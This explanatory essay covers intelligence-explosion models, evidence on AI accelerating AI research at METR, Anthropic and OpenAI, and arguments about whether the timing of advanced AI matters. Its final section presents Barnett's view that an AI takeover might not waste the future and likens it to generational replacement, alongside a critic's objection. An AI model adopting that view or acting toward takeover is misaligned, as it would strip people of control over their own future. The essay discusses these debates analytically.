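AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power as well as thought. The equation above assumes that more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) dropped this assumption and worked out what happens for different elasticities of substitution, the measure Nordhaus used for computers and other inputs.

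If the elasticity is above 1, thinking can replace computing power easily enough that progress still accelerates when λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

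If the elasticity is exactly 1, λ has to be multiplied by the share of research effort that comes from thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts this share at 0.7 for research in general, based on labour's share of research spending. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the product is 0.42, barely above β. Each doubling would then take only about 1.4 per cent less time than the last, and the whole series would take about 73 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 7.7 times. If the share were one third, progress would slow down.

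To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies use 2 per cent more computing per employee when its price relative to wages falls by 1 per cent, the elasticity is 2. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that thinking can replace computing power quite easily.

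Their other estimate assumes that researchers need experiments on models almost as large as the best ones. Such experiments have become more expensive as the best models have grown, even though each computation has become cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

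The data don't show which of these estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that, at every company and in every year, research used a third as much computing power as training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, nine times as much as final training runs. The two sources may classify the spending differently. Whitfill and Wu note that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time.

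Eth and Davidson argue that better software would itself relieve the shortage of computing power, because each experiment would need less of it. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments on it. This helps if experiments can stay at the same level of capability, but not if they have to keep up with the best models, because an improvement that makes an experiment ten times more efficient also lets the company train a model that is effectively ten times larger.

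A more promising answer is that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this kind of extrapolation, but if the ability to extrapolate stays fixed, it only allows more experiments at the start and doesn't remove the ceiling. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones. Eth and Davidson expect them to find ways round the limit, such as catching mistakes before an experiment starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear, but nobody has shown how far this could go.

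Training takes time too, often several months for the most capable models. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion more than prevent it. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut the training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable.

### Better researchers or more of them

A model that represents research effort as a single number implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does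 on those tasks with a given amount of computing power).

Progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do both improve fast enough. Suppose AI becomes more efficient but can do only half the tasks. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli uses, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times the output of people alone. But if AI could do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same AI labour would only be spread over more tasks.

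Tadepalli calculates separate rates of return for improvements in capability and efficiency, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. He estimates 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the simulations produced an explosion. The share was 85 per cent among the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and zero among the fifth with the slowest.

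The model leaves out the need for experiments and training runs, so the 49 per cent is not a forecast, and it should be lower if either is a serious bottleneck. The more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

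### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the current feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computers for training AI. AI that could do all AI research wouldn't guarantee such an acceleration, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI improved. This contradicts Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

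Their basic condition multiplies the strengths of the links in the loop:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. Past models scored 6.5 points higher for each increase of about 2.7 times in training computing power, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The condition holds if each point on the index raises research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

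Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the company's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which generously assumes that the older model gave no help and that the engineers' figure is accurate. The gain would have to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think four is probably an overestimate, and a gain in engineers' productivity also overstates the gain in research, which depends on computing power as well. They conclude that the feedback isn't currently strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

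The conclusion depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates besides the one they use. If research inputs still triple every year, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value they use) | 1 | 15% |
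| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, 9 per cent per point would already be enough. The same uncertainty dominates Tadepalli's results. The threshold could also be higher, because research inputs may be growing faster than threefold a year, which would imply a lower return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

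The 9 per cent is also an average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow in this way, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The calibration is better evidence that no explosion was under way by mid-2026 than that none will start soon.

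Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's even odds are compatible with their estimate because he derives what would eventually happen if AI kept improving at recent rates and took over more and more tasks.

### Accelerations that stall or stay narrow

Even if AI starts to speed up AI research, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues imagine training that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computation, making one of them infinitely efficient only halves the total. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other as well. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

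*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only so high. Many observers think such agents have so far found only low-hanging fruit. In the model, the robot can clear the lower branches very quickly, but its speed there is little guide to how soon it will reach the higher ones.

AI might also become far better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Researchers can check quickly whether a new algorithm uses less computing power, so AI systems can learn from many attempts. Ways of running a hospital or governing a country can't be tested as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration, in software, mathematics and similar fields, is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover methods that let it learn other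 skills.

Hardware won't stay fixed either, because better AI brings in revenue that companies spend on more chips and data, which make AI better still. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat software as one of several feedback loops, alongside AI that improves chips and AI that helps to produce more of them. The two hardware loops could sustain an acceleration that software alone couldn't, but factories and power stations take longer to build than software. Local opposition can also stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

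### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He says that ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow growth, and physical limits stop any process from growing quickly forever. He also points out that intelligence has tended to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

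Ideas get harder to find almost everywhere economists have looked, and β is in the equation to account for this. From farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. This rules out an explosion with a constant number of human researchers, but when AI does the research, the effort grows too. Eth and Davidson report one estimate that r has been about 7 for computer hardware, where ideas have certainly become harder to find. The objection therefore succeeds only if β is greater than λ, which the measurements don't establish.

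Bottlenecks are the most serious of Thorstad's objections. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, bottlenecks would prevent a lasting software explosion on fixed hardware.

Physical limits exist, but they affect the end of the process more than its beginning. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that the first AI able to do all AI research would be close to those limits, since humans are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, include a limit on software in their simulations. To estimate it, Davidson asked various people how much more efficient than a human brain software could become, then had others review the answers. He later accepted in an online discussion that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.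 Because the range is based on informal guesses, it can't exclude a low limit either.

The point about intelligence and computing power is correct, but how much it matters depends on the unit of measurement. On the Epoch index, each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points, so the score rises linearly as computing power grows exponentially. The growth equation measures software by how much research it does, and a gain of a few points on the index could greatly increase the amount of research. The objection does apply to anyone who thinks a thousandfold improvement in software means a mind a thousand times as intelligent. If better algorithms affect the index as computing power does, a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, would add about 45 points, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That would be an enormous advance, but nobody knows what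 an AI with such a score could do.

Thorstad is right that the evidence doesn't justify confidence in an explosion, but it doesn't justify confidence that there won't be one either, because most of the estimated ranges include both values that would lead to an explosion and values that wouldn't.

### From human-level AI to a settled future

The third step of the argument, that advanced AI may arrive abruptly, doesn't require an infinite series of doublings. A thousandfold improvement in software, or about ten doublings, can serve as a rough marker. If the first doubling takes a month and progress accelerates as in the earlier example, the thousandfold improvement takes about six months. If the first doubling takes six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate it does today, and progress slows, the same improvement takes about ten years.

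Neither figure measures how long it would take to settle the long-run future. The models start when AI can do all AI research, which might happen before it can do most other intellectual work. They stop once the software has improved, but an AGI-enforced constitution would also need robots, factories, and control over armies and police. Getting these could take years, though much better AI would probably speed this up. A group might secure its power sooner if its lead in software became large enough.

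The exponents strongly affect how large an advantage a company gains from a six-month lead. Suppose one company fully automates AI research six months before its rival, and its software takes a month to double in quality for the first time. When the rival reaches full automation, the leader's software is about 1,800 times as good as the rival's in the accelerating example and about 24 times as good in the slowing example. Either advantage would be very large, but a government would find it much easier to respond to the smaller one. Leaks or stolen software could reduce both.

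The exponents also affect how much of the alignment work people could leave until later. Suppose engineers pause for a month after the ninth doubling to test a new system, while a competitor at the same level carries on. During that month, the competitor's software becomes about 20 times better in the accelerating example, but only 23 per cent better in the slowing example, where the test results would still apply to roughly the same kind of system.

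## Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

The best way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to randomly choose which tasks people may use it on, then compare how long tasks take with and without it. METR has run two such trials with software developers. Writing software is only part of AI research, but AI does that part comparatively well.

### Randomised trials with developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. When developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 per cent longer on these tasks than on those where they could not use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

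Tasks took the developers about 19 per cent longer with AI, but they didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. This is a good reason to be careful with the self-reports that make up much of the evidence from AI companies.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with newer AI tools, 57 developers (10 of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers were 18 per cent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. New recruits were 4 per cent faster, with a confidence interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower.

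METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose every task takes an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for half of the tasks and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25 per cent. If developers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a saving of only 17 per cent. METR therefore thinks the true benefit is probably larger than it measured, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

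In a METR survey published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work about three times as fast and, depending on the question, 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back to March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

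### Agents that attempt whole research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to what an AI researcher does. They gave agents, systems that work through many steps on their own, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one question per agent. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

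The agents did all the engineering. They fixed their own computing problems, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but gave up the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts for faults that the human experts also found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. If AI can recognise bad research, developers might be able to use it to train AI to do better research. But both papers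 were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model. It is less clear how much the result matters for an intelligence explosion, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. If open-ended research is essential, it limits the gain from automating everything else, as in Tadepalli's model.

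Agents have also had difficulty improving at least one well-defined score. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each one per cent gain. The best two models gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent on budgets of up to $10,000. At the human rate, $10,000 of labour would produce a gain of about 4 per cent. METR considers the human figure very uncertain. Volunteers had also been improving the program for nearly two years already, so few easy gains were probably left.

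In November 2026 METR published tests of newer models' judgement. It asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind this figure. Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI needs no human. Claude leads a task (AL4) when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work, which means doing large parts of a task under close direction.

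Anthropic based its ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. It calls the index a prototype and says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area the index covers. The index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done, and a company could hand many tasks to AI without speeding up its work if those tasks had never caused delays.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, reports that by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

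An hour of an agent's running time isn't equal to an hour of a person's work, so the 3.1 doesn't mean OpenAI has effectively quadrupled its staff. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did very little high-level planning. OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these figures rise. For example, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

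AI companies choose which figures to release about AI's contribution to AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Anthropic has said that Claude writes 80 per cent of its code. As the amount of code grew, people couldn't review it quickly enough, and review became the new bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

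1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share is 2 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 times | 1.31 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 1.33 times | 1.85 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.82 times | 5.7 times | 10 times |

As AI gets faster, the share of research work it does soon matters more than its speed. If AI already does half of the work 12 times as fast, making it infinitely fast would raise the overall pace of research by only 8 per cent, but extending the same 12-fold speed-up to 90 per cent of the work would triple that pace.

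The law assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of tasks. In practice they can do more of whatever has become easier, such as trying ten experiments where they would once have carefully chosen one. That raises the gain somewhat. But the extra code may be worse, or serve projects nobody would have bothered with before. The amount of code is therefore a weak guide to progress, and can overstate or understate it.

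### Capability trends

Another approach is to ignore how companies do their research and check whether their models are improving faster. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
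| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, every four months between o1 and GPT-5, and every three months after that. This apparent acceleration is uncertain because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last doubling time was eight months if the true value is 5 hours, and about six weeks if it is 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR couldn't tell where its limit was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, managed at least 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

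METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the accompanying update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that progress is getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, with the strongest gains where a computer can check the answer. Exponential growth that continues at the same rate is fast progress but not an acceleration.

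AI may be improving more slowly at work inside companies than on tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. He finds that at OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. He had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, where the evidence for acceleration is strongest.

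Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 37 benchmarks instead of one set of tasks. Epoch AI believes that a faster trend began in early 2024. AI was presumably too weak then to have caused this by helping with research, given that it still slowed developers down in METR's trial a year later. Faster progress can therefore have other causes, so it isn't enough to show that AI is responsible.

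### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

In July 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5 that the model didn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Later cards gave higher estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times from the Haiku 5.5 card.

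From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. On 5 November it reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

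METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times what it was. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. But it notes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check.

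In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported a much larger effect, estimating on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if accurate, they would be consistent with a doubled pace, since under Amdahl's law a twelvefold gain on half of the work makes the whole only 1.85 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a gain close to twelvefold would make the feedback self-sustaining at Opus 4.8's level. The required gain would be larger for Anthropic's internal model, which is presumably more capable.

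Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it might help others go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers disagreed with each other about some of the findings. Their report is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but it covers only one company, and outsiders can't check its most important parts.

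According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the findings mean that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. This seems plausible but not certain, because the range for the overall speed-up starts at 1.3 and AI accounts for only part of it.

### A one-off gain or a loop that strengthens itself

Progress could double in pace even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose a company's models used to gain 5 index points every half-year, then gain 10 in the first half-year after AI begins to help. The table shows three ways progress might continue.

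| Half-year | Points gained after a single jump | With a permanently faster pace | With a loop that strengthens itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 3rd | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 4th | 5 | 10 | 28 |

Nobody could tell these apart after the first half-year. A self-strengthening loop would make the pace of progress keep rising with each generation of models, by more than growth in staff and computing power can explain. The comparison with staff and computing power matters because agents are expensive. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices. If faster progress depends on increasing this spending, it may level off when the spending does.

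The scores of the unreleased models that METR examined kept rising quickly after the release of Mythos. This makes a single jump at Mythos much less plausible than it would seem from Anthropic's public models alone. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, but this difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time, which fits a strengthening loop. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation. The evidence up to November 2026 therefore favours a faster pace over a single jump, but it can't show whether the pace will keep rising.

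In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several further measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than staff. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers rather than just helping them. Comparing the share with the pace of progress over several generations of models would help to show whether each gain in capability produces a larger gain in research or only raises spending on computing.

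## Arguments about whether an earlier or later date changes the outcome

If AI companies have doubled their pace, advanced AI could arrive years earlier than older trends implied. That would matter a great deal to people alive today, but it is less obvious that it would matter to anyone living a million years from now.

### Moving everything forward together

In 2014 Paul Christiano argued that faster progress in general does little for the far future. He imagined somebody magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People would have enjoyed the nineteenth century much more, but later events would have been the same, only a hundred years earlier. For example, the world would have had nuclear weapons by 1845, but whatever helped people avoid using them would also have come a century sooner.

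Christiano was answering the popular argument that progress has improved people's lives for centuries, so more of it should improve the future too. He accepts the history and thinks most people underestimate the benefits. But he thinks they came from better technology, which improves life at the time and helps people invent still better technology. This growth can't go on for ever, as Hanson had pointed out. If the world economy kept growing at 3.7 per cent a year, after 10,000 years it would be larger by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁸, which is far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Once people have discovered almost everything they can, their descendants will be about equally well off whether that happened in 2500 or in 2600.

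Christiano also thinks that almost everything that could permanently change humanity's prospects comes from human activity. Faster progress therefore brings forward the dangers almost as much as the means of dealing with them. The order in which these arrive matters much more than how soon they arrive. This is a reason to favour differential development, which means advancing protective knowledge or technology relative to dangerous kinds. Christiano considered it about ten times as important as general progress.

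The pace of progress might itself make a society better at solving its problems. Christiano found this idea interesting but speculative, because it requires evidence that getting rich quickly helps, not just that being rich does. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, considers a common version, that the world is most stable when the economy grows steadily by 3 to 5 per cent a year. If so, speeding up growth would be good at 2 per cent but might be harmful at 5.

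### Dangers that keep to the calendar

A reader objected that the timing of some dangers doesn't depend on human progress. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are examples, and an attack by hostile aliens might be another. A more advanced civilisation would have a better chance of surviving them. Even if the risk of such a disaster is only 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in the next thousand years is about 10 per cent.

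Christiano replied that the thousand-year total is irrelevant because getting one year ahead has the same effect as pausing all natural dangers for one year. He put the natural risk in a year at less than 0.01 per cent, so a whole extra year of worldwide progress would raise the chance of survival by less than that, and preparing directly for asteroids or volcanic winters would almost certainly be cheaper. The true figure may be smaller still, since Ord estimates from the fossil record that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001 per cent a year.

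The reader also made the more practical point that people know how to speed up progress, but it isn't clear that anyone can reliably change its direction or would know which direction was better. Christiano answered that research on institutions and decision-making had succeeded before and could do more. The reader's worry is fair for broad plans to steer civilisation, but it applies less to AI, where a company can decide to spend more on testing a system and less on training the next one.

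### What Ord's calculation shows

Ord has worked out what it would be worth to move all progress forward by d years. In his framework, where the area under a curve is the value of the whole future, this shifts the rest of the curve to the left. To find the effect, Ord divides the area into three pieces:

- A is the next d years as they would have been.
- B is everything after that until humanity's original end date.
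- C is the d years that would have followed if humanity had not ended then.

Without the change, the future is worth A + B. If the end date is fixed, people skip A but gain C, so the future is worth B + C. The difference is C − A. For a small d, each piece is roughly a thin rectangle, so

gain = d × (final value − present value)

If the end also comes d years sooner, people skip A and never get C. The future is then worth only B, and the change is

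loss = d × present value

Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner, but hears the same music minus one song.

If the sun burning out or an asteroid strike ended humanity, the date wouldn't depend on how fast humanity had progressed. A nuclear war, the exhaustion of some vital resource, or a slow build-up of bureaucracy would probably come sooner if progress came sooner. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. But he points out that histories of how much progress has improved life contain no evidence about which kind to expect, even though whether more progress is good depends on it.

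Advancing progress can have positive expected value even if it would probably bring humanity's end forward too. If progress is advanced by d years and p is the probability that the end date is fixed, the expected gain is d × (p × final value − present value), which is positive whenever p is greater than the present value divided by the final value. If humanity's last years will be ten times as good as the present ones, as in one of Ord's examples, any probability above 10 per cent is enough.

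A delay of d years has the opposite effects. It reduces the future's total value if the end date is fixed, and adds d years at today's level if the end date is delayed too.

Neither effect grows with the length of the future. If humanity has a million years left, and they are five times as good as the present on average and ten times as good at the end, the whole future is worth five million years like this one. Advancing progress by a year adds the value of at most nine present years, or about two millionths of the total. A side effect that changed the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would matter more.

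Ord allows an exception for such side effects. Getting a year ahead can be worthwhile if it avoids a year's risk, even when humanity's end depends on its own actions. In the same example, if the risk is one in 10,000 a year, avoiding a year of it is worth 500 years like the present, while skipping the year loses only one.

Whether the arrival date of advanced AI changes the outcome depends on which of two kinds of danger is larger. Background risk accumulates with every year spent without advanced AI, as the risk of nuclear war might. Transition risk is the one-off danger of introducing advanced AI. An earlier date reduces background risk, if advanced AI would help with it, but can't by itself reduce transition risk. A reader discussing *Existential risk and economic growth*, a paper that models how growth affects danger, compared the problem to deciding whether to walk or run in the rain.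 Running shortens the time spent under falling drops, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, a runner would hit as many as a walker.

All of this concerns civilisation moving forward as a whole, which isn't what people usually mean by an earlier date for AI. If advanced AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2045, the courts, armies, governments and alignment methods of 2045 won't arrive with it. So Christiano's argument still allows the date of AI to matter, but only through something that doesn't speed up along with AI.

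### The cost of waiting

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that every year of delay in settling space wastes resources, as stars burn unused, that could have supported an enormous number of lives. He nevertheless concluded that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should care far more about safety than about speed, because a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the available resources, while a catastrophe could lose all of them.

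Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that having advanced AI one year earlier would gain humanity about one part in 10 billion of the resources it could eventually reach. On that estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in 10 billion, and a century's delay if it lowers the risk by more than one in 100 million. But a delay that raised the risk would both lose resources and make an existential catastrophe more likely. The argument implies that the direct loss from waiting hardly matters, but it doesn't establish that waiting is safer.

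According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, many writers use that phrase for what would be lost if humanity died out, but Bostrom used it in his paper's title to refer to the loss from delay. Taken alone, the loss from delay is a reason to hurry.

His comparison also assumes an impersonal view, which counts people who may exist in the future as well as those who exist now. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, delay does much more harm, because many people alive today would die before advanced AI could produce the medicine that might have saved them. Matthew Barnett, one of the three writers who argued that the future of AI is already written, credits the economist Chad Jones with this point. Barnett thinks that people now alive should prefer faster progress unless they are unusually averse to risk or think that AI will probably kill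 everyone. Several economists and philosophers have calculated the best date under each view, and their results depend heavily on the assumed size of the risk.

### Would a takeover waste the future?

Barnett also disputes the impersonal case for delay. Like MacAskill, he notes that AI systems that took over would probably go on to build a civilisation, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing behind. Bostrom's argument doesn't apply directly to an AI takeover, because somebody would still be using the stars' resources. Barnett concludes that most people who call for delay rely, often without noticing, on a preference for the human species.

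He compares a takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, in which everyone who once ran the world also disappears. He agrees that being killed by AI would be a disaster for its victims, but he thinks this is a reason to count the interests of people alive today, who would also lose from a long delay.

A critic replied that Barnett had made the very controversial assumption that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one. The critic said the AIs might not be conscious, and might not care about any of the things that make human lives worth living. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could be much worse than ours or much better, and that without evidence he would rather not assume either.

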